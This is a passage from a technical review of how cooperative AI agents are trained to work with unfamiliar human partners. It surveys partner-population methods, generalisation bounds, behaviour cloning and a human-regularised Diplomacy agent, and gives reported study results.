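To compare the frontier with real behaviour, the researchers asked eight people with no experience of the robot to use it in virtual reality, along with one researcher who deliberately tried to make it fail. For both robot policies, all of this behaviour fell below the frontier, which means RIGID had found movements at least as natural that caused worse failures. The researcher also found the policy with the larger area easier to defeat, as just extending an arm sent the robot into an unstable rotation.

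Another 15 people compared movements from RIGID with human users' movements that had similar naturalness scores, judging which were closer to the original simulated person's movements. They saw no large difference, so the discriminator's scores roughly agreed with human judgment.

Nine users are too few to show that the frontier includes every possible failure. When He and colleagues repeated the search with a different measure of naturalness, they found failures that the first search had missed.

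They also used RIGID to compare four ways of training the robot:

| Training partners | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| Varied people, with a learned summary of their movements (PALM) | 0.668 | 95% |
| One simulated person, plus failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

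More variety was not enough. Training with three people made the robot somewhat more robust but less successful in normal use. PALM did worse than the original robot on both measures, although the article's text describes it as more robust. The best results came from using the failures that RIGID had found as 15% of the robot's training partners. This in effect adds the missing types to the prior, but they have to be found first.

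The discriminator learned what counts as "natural" from only ten minutes of a simulated person's movements, and it judged each moment separately. This made it better at recognising an unusual position than unusual timing, such as a long hesitation with the arm in an ordinary place. The basic robot had no memory, so its failures show the limits of a fixed policy. An agent that adapts to its partner might avoid some of these failures but have others.

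### What a generalisation bound covers

In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) prove a mathematical guarantee for RILI, a method for robots that meet the same person repeatedly. After each interaction, the robot estimates the person's current strategy. From the last few strategies, it infers the rule by which the person changes strategy and uses it to predict the next one. For example, one person may copy the robot's last choice, while another always avoids it.

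The guarantee concerns a robot that has trained with N people, each drawn at random from some distribution of such rules. The cost of an interaction runs from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds:

average cost over the whole distribution ≤ average cost with the N people + √[ (KL + log(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N ]

KL is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the robot's learned description of its partners has moved from the standard bell curve it started with. The last term is the safety margin, which shrinks as N grows. If KL were zero, the margin at 95% confidence would be 0.26 with 40 people and 0.06 with 1,000, but in practice it is larger.

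Parekh and Losey checked the bound in a game of tag, in which the robot tries to reach a partner hiding on a circle. Each simulated partner moves around the circle by its own fixed step between rounds. The researchers trained robots with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners, fixed the robots' weights, and tested them with 1,000 new partners from the same distribution. The average cost stayed below the bound each time and fell as the number of training partners rose.

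The bound covers new people only if they come from the same distribution as the people in training. It gives no information about anyone else, however many people the robot has trained with. It also limits only the average cost, and an average of 0.05 could mean slight trouble with everyone or complete failure with one person in 20.

Real people's strategies fell outside the simulated distribution. Parekh and Losey asked participants in an online survey how they would avoid the robot, and the answers gave four new rules. All four responded to where the robot had just been, whereas the simulated partners had ignored the robot. The trained robots performed worse with partners who followed the new rules. RILI recovered during 1,000 further interactions, almost matching a robot that was always given its partner's hiding place, but only because it kept changing its weights. The bound applies only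 to fixed weights, so it doesn't cover this recovery either.

One of the four rules was to go to the point directly opposite the robot. In later laboratory trials with people, the players always did this. The researchers then limited how far a player could move in one step, to encourage more varied behaviour. A bound for the simulated population would have been correct, but it would have given no information about the most common human strategy.

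### Newer tests

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly used small networks and simple games. More recent tests use larger populations and harder tasks, but the problem remains.

In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) built five simulated care tasks, including feeding a person and brushing their teeth. For each task, they trained 630 simulated people with different habits, disabilities and preferences. Some prefer a lighter touch, and others want the robot to move faster. The robot trained with some of these people and was tested with others. It did worse with people who had new combinations of preferences, but the gap shrank considerably when the training and test groups were similar.

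This is expected if the training population acts as a prior. But the robot also receives each person's preferences as input, so it doesn't have to infer them. Some of the gap may come from the robot not knowing how to act on an unfamiliar combination of preferences.

In *MetaMind* (2026), researchers replaced one randomly chosen member of a trained team with an agent from a separately trained population, using combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Averaged over eight scenarios, the median win rate was 62.7% for MetaMind, which tries to infer what other agents intend, and 25.9% for a rival called MARIE. MetaMind could first fine-tune its inference on a few games, so the result partly reflects an adjustment made after training. The replacement had also learned the same task, so this tests how teams handle clashing conventions more than how they handle unfamiliar kinds of partner.

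*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. It tests two ways of training transformers to adapt in context, both of which had worked well in tasks without a partner. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on records of other agents learning a task, from their first random moves to expert play, in the hope that it will learn to improve the same way. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict the action an expert would take, given some earlier play in the same task.

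The training partners were agents trained with reinforcement learning, using four methods designed to make them diverse. The test partners followed hand-written rules. The game was OvercookedV2, in which part of the kitchen is hidden, the recipe changes after each successful delivery, and wrong deliveries incur a penalty.

Both methods often scored lower than an agent that acted at random, and they did not clearly improve as they gained experience with a partner. The same happened in unfamiliar kitchens. Giving the networks a different amount of history or showing them their partner's actions did not solve the problem.

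Unfamiliar partners may not be the only cause of these results. The networks learned from recordings in a difficult game, so they may not have mastered the cooking either. The penalty for wrong deliveries may also help explain why random play did better, since an agent that rarely delivers anything rarely loses points. If the rule-based partners had merely been rare types under a well-learned prior, the agents should have started badly and then recovered, but their scores didn't improve. Scores would be expected to stay low if the agents had settled on the wrong type, or had never learned to adapt to partners at all.

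## Synthetic training partners and the people they assume

An agent can rarely practise with thousands of real people, so its training partners are usually artificial. Every method of generating these partners varies some of their traits and keeps the rest the same. Because the training population acts as a prior, choosing a method is in effect making an assumption about how people vary.

Self-play makes the narrowest assumption, that everyone shares the agent's own habits, skill and speed. Other methods widen the population of training partners without using recordings of people.

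### Partners with different habits and skills

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which adds variety in training partners' conventions, such as which side to pass on, and in their skill, since some people are experts and others are still learning.

The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play in a version of Overcooked. Each agent started from different random weights, so they could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave 96 partners for training a final agent with a memory. The partners no longer learned, so the final agent had to adapt to them. If it was paired with all of them equally often, a third of its pairings were with untrained agents acting on random weights.

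To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues also trained agents without the earlier copies, or with partners whose networks differed in size and in whether they had memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a 540-timestep game with three kinds of test partner.

| Training partners | Model fitted to human games | New self-play agents | Untrained agents |
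|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels (Fictitious Co-Play) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The partners' range of skill made the largest difference. Varying their networks helped only when the weaker partners were missing, perhaps because small networks also play worse.

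In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with a self-play agent or one trained with a model fitted to a few human games. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. An agent trained without the earlier copies did worse with people too.

One reason may be that the participants rarely moved. Fully trained agents keep moving, so an agent that has practised only with them has little experience of a partner who stands still. One participant noticed that some agents walked around people in the way, while others got stuck until the person moved.

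Still, an untrained network is an odd stand-in for a beginner. A person who has just read the instructions knows what a pot is for but may hesitate or press the wrong key, while an untrained network has learned nothing about the task. A half-trained network may have learned one step of the recipe but not another. The experiment removed both kinds of weak partner together, so it doesn't show which kind prepared the agent for people.

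### Partners who want something else

Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play, however clumsy, was learning to maximise the game's score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that people often have other aims, even when they know what earns points.

One example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so all the self-play partners learned to cook only onions. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners adds onions to the pot and makes the soup worthless.

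Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a private reward:

hidden reward = w<sub>1</sub> × event<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × event<sub>2</sub> + …

The events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup, and a program draws their weights at random. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will seek them out regardless of the score. Each partner trains alongside another player that is rewarded only for the ordinary score. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers keep the partners whose event counts differ most.

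Half of the 36 partners in the final pool have private rewards, and the other half play for the ordinary score in varied ways. This split implies a probability of one half that a person only wants points.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions from the current state of the game, solves the partner's problem under some hidden reward. This result is weaker than it may seem, because a hidden reward that is always zero leaves the partner indifferent between all policies and so makes every policy a solution. Which people the population covers depends on the behaviour that the sampled weights actually produce.

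In Distant Tomato, the sampled weights did produce partners that favored tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in pots, the Hidden-Utility agent scored 278 points, while agents trained by three other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, scored between 16 and 23.

The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and clearly preferred the Hidden-Utility agent. They then played for the highest score. In Distant Tomato, the Hidden-Utility agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot an average of 1.41 times, which the other agents never did. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others, so preparing for tomato lovers barely lowered its score. Its advantage was smaller in the three kitchens that had only onions. It did better than the other agents in Counter Circuit,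 the most complex of the three, but about the same in the other two.

The method covers only preferences that the designer's list of events can express. Yu and colleagues listed events that earn points and interactions with objects, so the method has no obvious way to represent someone who dislikes being crowded or wants to work slowly. Their proof also excludes people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

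### Partners who take detours

Three methods from 2026 vary the training partners in other ways. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train partners to avoid particular states, where a state is a complete description of the game at one moment. The partner receives a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to a blocked state, but it still has to finish the task, so it learns a detour. The agent isn't told which state its partner is avoiding. Half of the agent's partners are copies of itself, and the other half take these detours.

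This population assumes that people are competent but sometimes take a roundabout route for reasons the agent can't see. Some states are hard to avoid, however. A cook who can't go near the plates will never serve a soup. The researchers therefore estimate how much each block would lower the score, and choose blocked states with this probability:

P(state) ∝ exp(−β × loss in score)

At first β is zero, so all states are equally likely. As β rises to 1 during training, the blocks that ruin the partner's play become rare.

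In one test, four agents on a small grid had to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, so agents trained separately often clash. Agents trained with State-Blocked Coordination scored 957 with separately trained partners, almost as much as the 982 they scored with copies of themselves. Agents trained by five other methods scored at least 943 with copies but no more than 236 with separately trained partners.

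Kang and colleagues then tested their method with 40 people in the five original Overcooked kitchens. It scored highest in every kitchen and had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated it the smoothest to work with. The researchers tuned their own method separately for each environment but used the official versions of the other methods, which may explain some of the difference. The blocked partners also leave out people who struggle with the task itself, such as someone who has forgotten the recipe.

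### Partners with human limits

No completed study has tested how people work with agents trained by the other two methods. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes the first, which limits what training partners can perceive and how fast they can respond. The paper uses Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently. The agent controls the main engine, its partner controls the side thrusters, and neither can land the craft alone.

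The partners' limits come from research on human perception and movement. On average, a partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and 60 to 80 milliseconds to carry out an action. It must then wait another 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can act again. These delays vary from moment to moment and are occasionally long. Partners also miss small changes. The smallest change in speed they notice ranges from about 7% for the most sensitive partners to about 11% for the least sensitive.

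These partners all want to land well and do as well as their limits allow, so the people they represent differ in speed and perception but not in their aims. Simmons and colleagues avoided private rewards because they thought designers would build in their own ideas about people's preferences, while reaction times can be measured. The partners also learn to fly alone and can't see what the agent is doing with the main engine, so they are like people who concentrate on their own job.

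To check whether the partners resemble people, the researchers compared solo flights by 45 limited partners, 45 unlimited agents, and 20 people who had never played. The limited partners were 4.12 from the people on a combined measure of 22 features, and the unlimited agents were 7.41 away. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart. The limits made play more humanlike, but a clear difference remained.

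Some of the remaining differences would matter for a hesitant beginner. The limited partners still react too quickly, act too often and vary too little. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, compared with 131 for the limited partners. People also pressed nothing for 45% of the time, compared with 31%, and varied much more in how long they held the main engine on.

Training with these partners gave no general advantage in tests with artificial partners. Simmons and colleagues found no reliable difference between their agent and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play or another population method when neither had trained with the kind of partner in the test. Their agent outperformed the Fictitious Co-Play agent with new partners that had human limits, but those partners came from the same generator as their agent's training partners. A study with 100 people is planned.

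### Partners written in words

In *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads about a game and describes possible styles of play, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It writes more descriptions than needed and keeps the best. A language model then turns each description into a short program that plays the game. Another model watches the program play and judges whether it follows the description, and a third suggests improvements.

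PopGen's population consists of people with a recognisable style that can be described in a sentence. One of the researchers' criteria for a good description is whether a real player could plausibly play that way, but a language model judges this too. The prior therefore depends on a language model's idea of how people play, and may omit people whose style is mixed or hard to name.

The descriptions make the partner population unusually easy to inspect, but they don't reliably match how the partners play. In Overcooked, the judging model accepted only 63% of the trial games as matching the description. When the language model instead wrote a reward for the partner to learn from, the figure was only 41%. A designer would need to watch the partners play, as well as read their descriptions, to know what the agent learned to expect.

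The tests used hand-written partners that PopGen's language models had never seen. In Overcooked, the PopGen agent split its work fairly evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, collecting soup and serving it, depending on what its partner left undone. The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents never loaded an onion. Most of the partners they had trained with fetched onions themselves, so the agents had learned to leave this to others. Both scored zero with their worst test partner.

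PopGen's average with its worst partner was 31, but this varied greatly between training runs. Its average over all test partners was higher than that of the strongest rival, though the ranges overlapped. The test also suited PopGen, because the partners it trained with and the test partners were all programs that each had one distinctive style, and people may be less consistent. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that they need a human study to show whether the method helps with human partners.

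### Can varied kitchens replace varied partners?

All these methods vary the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the kitchen instead. Their agent trains only by self-play, but each episode takes place in a new layout from a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> of them. They call this Cross-Environment Cooperation. Its objective is:

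J(π) = E<sub>kitchen ~ M</sub> [ S(π, π, kitchen) ]

Here M is the distribution of kitchens, and π appears twice because the agent's partner is a copy of itself.

Varying the layout during training may help an agent work with new partners because habits tied to one layout stop working. An agent that always plays in the same kitchen can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button. In a new kitchen, it needs habits that work more widely, such as getting out of its partner's way. People may share some of these habits.

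Jha and colleagues tested the idea with 80 people, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The Cross-Environment agent had never seen either kitchen, but it scored higher with people than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. But people rated the Cross-Environment agent better than E3T, and it collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that it scored lower than E3T partly because it accommodated people even when they played badly.

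These results show that an agent can learn something useful about working with people from a single partner if it trains with that partner in enough different kitchens. But the agent may still have its own conventions. For example, an agent that always walks clockwise does well with a copy of itself in any kitchen, so self-play doesn't teach it to walk the other way. The generator also rotates kitchens at random, but this doesn't help, because a clockwise route stays clockwise when the kitchen is rotated.

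Zhang and colleagues later found such conventions. They trained several agents across many kitchens and placed each in the same corner of Coordination Ring with an onion. Some tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler game, two players had to stand on the same one of two goals. Cross-Environment agents coped when the goals moved, but their scores fell when they met an unfamiliar partner.

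There is some independent evidence for this too. Kang and colleagues compared agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation and by Fictitious Co-Play in four kitchens:

| Kitchen | Cross-Environment, with copies | Cross-Environment, with separately trained partners | Fictitious Co-Play, with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 82 | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 203 | 175 | 166 |
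| Cramped Room | 221 | 219 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 112 | 81 | 140 |

The Cross-Environment agents did worse with separately trained partners in three of the four kitchens, as we would expect if they relied on conventions. They also had no clear advantage over Fictitious Co-Play in any kitchen, although Jha and colleagues had found a large average advantage. Scores for the same method vary considerably between laboratories, so neither comparison is decisive.

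### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, uses the conventions that remain. In the first stage, several agents train by self-play across many kitchens. The researchers save a version of each agent early, midway and late in training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. In the second stage, a new agent with a memory trains with all three saved versions of six of these agents, again in many kitchens. Its partners differ in habits and skill, and it can't rely on a familiar layout.

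According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group tried to combine the two kinds of variety but got poor results with standard networks. The new method therefore adds a task in which the agent predicts the next state of the game at each timestep from its memory and its own action. The next state also depends on the partner, so a good prediction requires some expectation of what the partner will do. Without this task, scores with separately trained partners clearly dropped.

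In the human study, 73 people each played six games in one of two kitchens, with a different kind of agent each time. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent, which had never trained in either kitchen, earned more on average than the other five kinds, which included Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

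This is good evidence for the complete method, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed. Compared with Cross-Environment Cooperation, the new agent had both more partners and the prediction task, and the study with people didn't test these two changes separately. The study also left out E3T, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation when paired with people in the earlier study.

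The agent's memory gives some indication of what it learned about its partners. From that memory, a simple classifier could identify whether an artificial partner came from early, middle or late training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The researchers also applied the classifier to games with people. The people it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the labels matched reported experience only loosely.

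The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion next to a pot that contained one, while a pot farther away contained two. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the nearer pot, where the partner was likely to add the last one. With a weaker partner, it more often walked to the other pot and completed that soup itself. The agent in the opening case failed to make this kind of adjustment.

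But the agent's scale for skill comes from networks at different points in their training. A person who knows the recipe but reacts slowly has no exact place on it, and the agent may treat them like a half-trained network. The agent also predicted people's movements better when the team scored well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled people are easier to predict. Another possible explanation is that the people who did badly were those least like the agent's training partners.

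### Why more diversity can hurt

If a designer adds every kind of partner, the ones that behave unlike any person take probability away from the ones that resemble people, because the probabilities in a prior have to add up to one.

Suppose four of 20 training partners resemble people, and a designer adds 80 that don't. The probability of a humanlike partner falls from 20% to 4%, so the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:24. If each action by a real person doubles these odds, the agent now needs five actions instead of two to reach at least even odds that its partner is humanlike.

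This sets an ideal agent back by only a few moves. A real network may lose more, because it plays fewer training games with each humanlike partner and also has to learn responses to all the others. The extra partners can also change the agent's opening moves, which have to work tolerably well across the whole population.

When Kang and colleagues made every state equally likely to be blocked throughout training, the training partners became more varied, but the agent's score with separately trained partners in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. An agent trained with partners that can't reach the plates mainly learns to work with partners that have that limitation.

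Yu and colleagues similarly found that scores with models of people fell in two kitchens when they kept all their randomly generated partners, including near-duplicates. But keeping them all also reduced the share of partners playing for the ordinary score from half (18 of 36) to a third (18 of 54), which may have mattered as much as the duplicates.

Adapting to a wide range of partners may also hurt performance when the task leaves little room for variety. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* compared two methods built for broad populations with a simpler agent trained as a best response to a fixed set of partners. The simpler agent performed best in Forced Coordination, where each cook must keep to one role. The paper suggests that preparing for uncooperative partners made the other agents less effective there, but it didn't test this directly.

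Some methods make the problem worse by rewarding partners for playing well with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) describes how such partners can learn a secret handshake, in which they make a particular opening move and sabotage the game if the other player doesn't give the expected reply. This counts as diversity in training, but a person trying to do well at the game has no reason to do it.

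Chaudhary and colleagues instead search for difficult partners among those that a separate network can imitate. The network was trained only on cooperative play, and its weights stay fixed during the search. The search favors partners who do much better with copies of themselves than with the agent. A partner who can't cook does badly with both, so the search doesn't favor it. In live tests with people, the resulting agent did better than agents trained by five earlier methods.

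Diversity is also hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues calculated how differently the partners in each population would act in the same situations. In the two kitchens where people played, the partners from CoMeDi, a method that encourages incompatible conventions, were the most diverse. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the least diverse partners, yet its agent did best with people. This shows that a designer can't choose a population by this number alone, though it doesn't prove that CoMeDi's extra diversity was harmful, because the methods differ in other ways. Teiletche and colleagues point out that two cooks who carry onions along different routes may be following the same strategy.

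In their own experiment, Teiletche and colleagues found that a few well-chosen styles gave most of the benefit. They trained agents in Overcooked with one to eight different PopGen partners, keeping total training the same. Agents trained with one or two partners always failed completely with at least one test partner. Adding the fourth raised the average score by 34%, but further partners added little. Four may be enough for this game because it has only a handful of jobs, and the test partners were themselves specialists.

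Unrealistic partners can still be useful. The random opponents in the experiments by Weis and colleagues led agents to cooperate, and the weak copies in Fictitious Co-Play helped with people even though people don't play like untrained networks. A partner's usefulness depends on whether the response an agent learns with it is also useful with people. An agent that learns to walk around a partner who stands still for no reason can do the same with a person, but it can't use the right reply to a secret handshake that people don't know.

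*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers can't create a separate partner for every possible strategy in a complex task. It recommends focusing training on the strategies closest to those people use, but finding these takes at least some data from people.

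## Priors built from human data

A designer can use behaviour cloning, which means recording people as they play and training a network to imitate them, instead of guessing how people play. For each recorded moment, the network receives a description of the game and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training raises the probability of the action the person took. The finished clone is a human proxy that an agent can practise with for as many games as it needs.

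Cloning can pick up habits that no designer would think to list. But the resulting prior covers only the people who were recorded, and cloning fails to reproduce some of their behavior.

### Training with a cloned cook

Carroll and colleagues paired up people online and recorded them playing Overcooked for about three minutes at a time. They discarded unfinished games and any in which the pair scored less than one person could have alone. That left 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens. They split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for the person in simulated tests.

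Clones trained on so little data sometimes repeated an action forever, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three timesteps in the same place. In most kitchens, an agent that practised only with a competent clone learned to let the clone do all the work. The researchers therefore had the agent start practising with copies of itself and switch gradually to the clone.

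Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. In three kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two agents, which were trained without human data. In the remaining two, it scored about as high as the better of them. In Coordination Ring, the agents trained without human data kept walking one way round and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent tended to adapt to the person's route when it was carrying onions.

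These scores leave out 41 games in which people barely cooperated and mostly seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance. Recordings of two people cooking together are unlikely to include this behavior, but an agent that works with the public will encounter it.

The benefit may also have come mostly from variety in training rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. Clones act more randomly than self-play partners, so the agent practised in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues didn't rule this explanation out, but they thought it unlikely because an agent trained in a small population had much the same trouble with people as the self-play agent, and planning programs had similar trouble in simulated tests with a clone.

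### Why one clone is a narrow prior

Suppose half of the recorded cooks always carry their onions clockwise round the kitchen, and the other half always go anticlockwise. At the start of each trip, both directions are equally common in the recordings, so a clone that can't remember earlier trips, like the ones in this study, picks a direction at random each time. In a game of ten trips, half of the real cooks go clockwise every time, while the clone does so in one game out of 1,024.

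The clone averages two kinds of people and behaves like neither. As a prior, it assigns all probability to a single type, so an agent that trains with it has nothing to infer about its partner. After nine clockwise trips, an ideal agent with this prior still gives both directions equal probability on the tenth. Giving the agent a memory doesn't help, because the partner's earlier trips never predicted later ones in training. It could help to add memory to the clone, if there are enough recordings for the clone to learn that people stick to a direction.

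Unlike people, the clones also didn't adjust to the agent. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the hatch by the same path, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. An agent trained with a clone can't learn that people will adjust to it.

### People who repeat their mistakes

One way to keep people distinct is to build the prior out of whole policies. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from an older model called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually do what is best for them but make random errors:

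P(sequence of actions) ∝ exp(β × total reward)

The higher β is, the rarer the errors. If the agent already knows what the person wants, this model never learns from what the person does. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a commuter takes a longer route to work four days in a row, and the model still confidently predicts the shorter route on the fifth. Their alternative applies the same formula to policies:

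P(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy))

J is the expected reward from following that policy. The distribution over policies is a prior over types of people, which the agent can update as it watches the person. Suppose both models give the longer route a probability of 12% on the first morning, and every policy in the distribution keeps to one route. If the commuter takes the longer route that morning, the new model gives a probability of 100% that they will take it again, while the old model still gives 12%.

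There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state of the game and 1,000 random numbers. Each draw of the numbers produces a different policy, and training favours policies that score well and differ from one another. To predict people, they sampled 50,000 of these policies, played a game with each, and trained a transformer to forecast the next action. This is also meta-training, with the sampled policies as the partner population.

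The prior uses only the rules and rewards of the game, and no human data. Laidlaw and Dragan compared its predictions with Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three kitchens. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as a clone trained on other games from the same kitchen, while Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance. That comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage over Boltzmann rationality, because people were standing still in most of the recorded actions. With those actions excluded, Boltzmann rationality did better, though still worse than the other two.

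There is less evidence that this prior produces better teammates. Agents trained with the sampled policies outscored agents trained with Boltzmann rationality, but their test partner was a clone rather than a live person. Adding a memory made little difference to their scores, possibly because the clone had no memory and so lacked the consistency that the agents had trained for.

The formula also fits beginners poorly. A policy's probability falls exponentially with the reward it gives up, so someone who delivers hardly any soup gets an extremely low prior probability.

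### Generating partners who resemble the recorded ones

Liang and colleagues learn from recordings how players differ, and then generate new players. In their method, GAMMA, an encoder network reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style in 16 numbers, called z. A decoder network predicts the player's actions from z and the game so far. Training minimises:

loss = −Σ log P(action | z, game so far) + w × D(encoder's estimate of z, standard bell curve)

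D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and w sets its weight. The first part of the loss makes z informative about the player. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so a random draw from the curve gives a plausible partner. The agent meets a newly drawn partner in every episode. In the example of the two walking directions, z can record which way a player goes, and each generated partner can keep to its direction.

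The recordings can come from people or from artificial partners. Liang and colleagues had only 20 to 50 human games per kitchen, so their best version learns first from 100,000 games between artificial partners. They then fine-tune it on the human games and change how it samples:

z ~ N(z̄, I), where z̄ is the average z of the recorded people

This centres the prior on the recorded people but leaves its width unchanged, so the human games determine what a typical partner is like but not how much partners vary.

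Eighty people played one-minute games with agents trained in different ways, in two kitchens called Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second kitchen adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The artificial population in the table comes from a method that rewards partners for acting differently from each other.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
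|---|---|---|
| One clone of the recorded people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from the recorded people | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Artificial population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from the artificial population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated from both, centred on people | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Replacing the single clone with a spread of generated people helped in one kitchen but not the other, probably because there were too few games to learn the spread from. The combined version scored highest in both kitchens, but its lead over the single clone in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant. The difference between the last two rows is the fairest measure of what the human games added. It is 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, where it barely exceeds its standard error.

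Fine-tuning on a small amount of human data can also make an agent perform worse. In an earlier round of tests with people, fine-tuning the whole network, instead of only the decoder, on the human games cut the average score in Multi-strategy Counter from 104 to 34. Liang and colleagues think the network had overfitted to the few games available. In later simulations, a stronger penalty for departing from the original network largely fixed the problem.

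### A distribution over habits in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and it is hard to win without help from rivals. Players can't talk in the "no-press" version, so they have to show their willingness to cooperate through their moves. Agents trained by self-play don't share people's expectations about cooperation, and they do badly when they play this version with people.

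Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, model each player as someone who wants to score well without straying far from human habits. A cloned policy, τ, represents the habits. The player maximises:

expected score − λ × D(player's policy, τ)

The best policy for a given λ is then:

P(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(expected score of move ÷ λ)

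Suppose people choosing between two moves pick the familiar one 80% of the time, although the other would raise their expected score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A player with a λ of 0.1 picks the better move 23% of the time. This rises to 65% with a λ of 0.01 and to nearly 100% with a λ of 0.001.

Each λ defines a type of player, and the designers set the probability of each type. After the first turn, their agent gives equal probability to four values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 for every player. It uses the lowest value for its own play, so it mostly pursues its own score while expecting others to follow habit more closely. Anyone can read this prior, as in HBA, but the agent doesn't revise it for individual players as HBA does. A rival who keeps making unconventional moves gets the same four probabilities as everyone else. The types also differ only in how closely they follow the average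 habits, so τ would still blend two groups with opposite habits.

Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. An equal share of the score would be about 14%.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (λ of 0.01 or 0.1 in training) | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 in training) | 26% | 3 |
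| Best response to the clone | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The agents with a range of types also did better than the best response to a single clone, but each of these averages has a standard error of three or four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament doesn't clearly separate the top three agents or show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap was much wider in games among artificial players, where the agents with a range of types scored 28% to 29% and the best response to a single clone scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that clones blunder more often than the people they imitate, so an agent that trains only with a clone learns to rely on mistakes that people rarely make.

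### How much human data is enough?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero. Because hints are scarce, experienced players rely on conventions that let each hint convey more.

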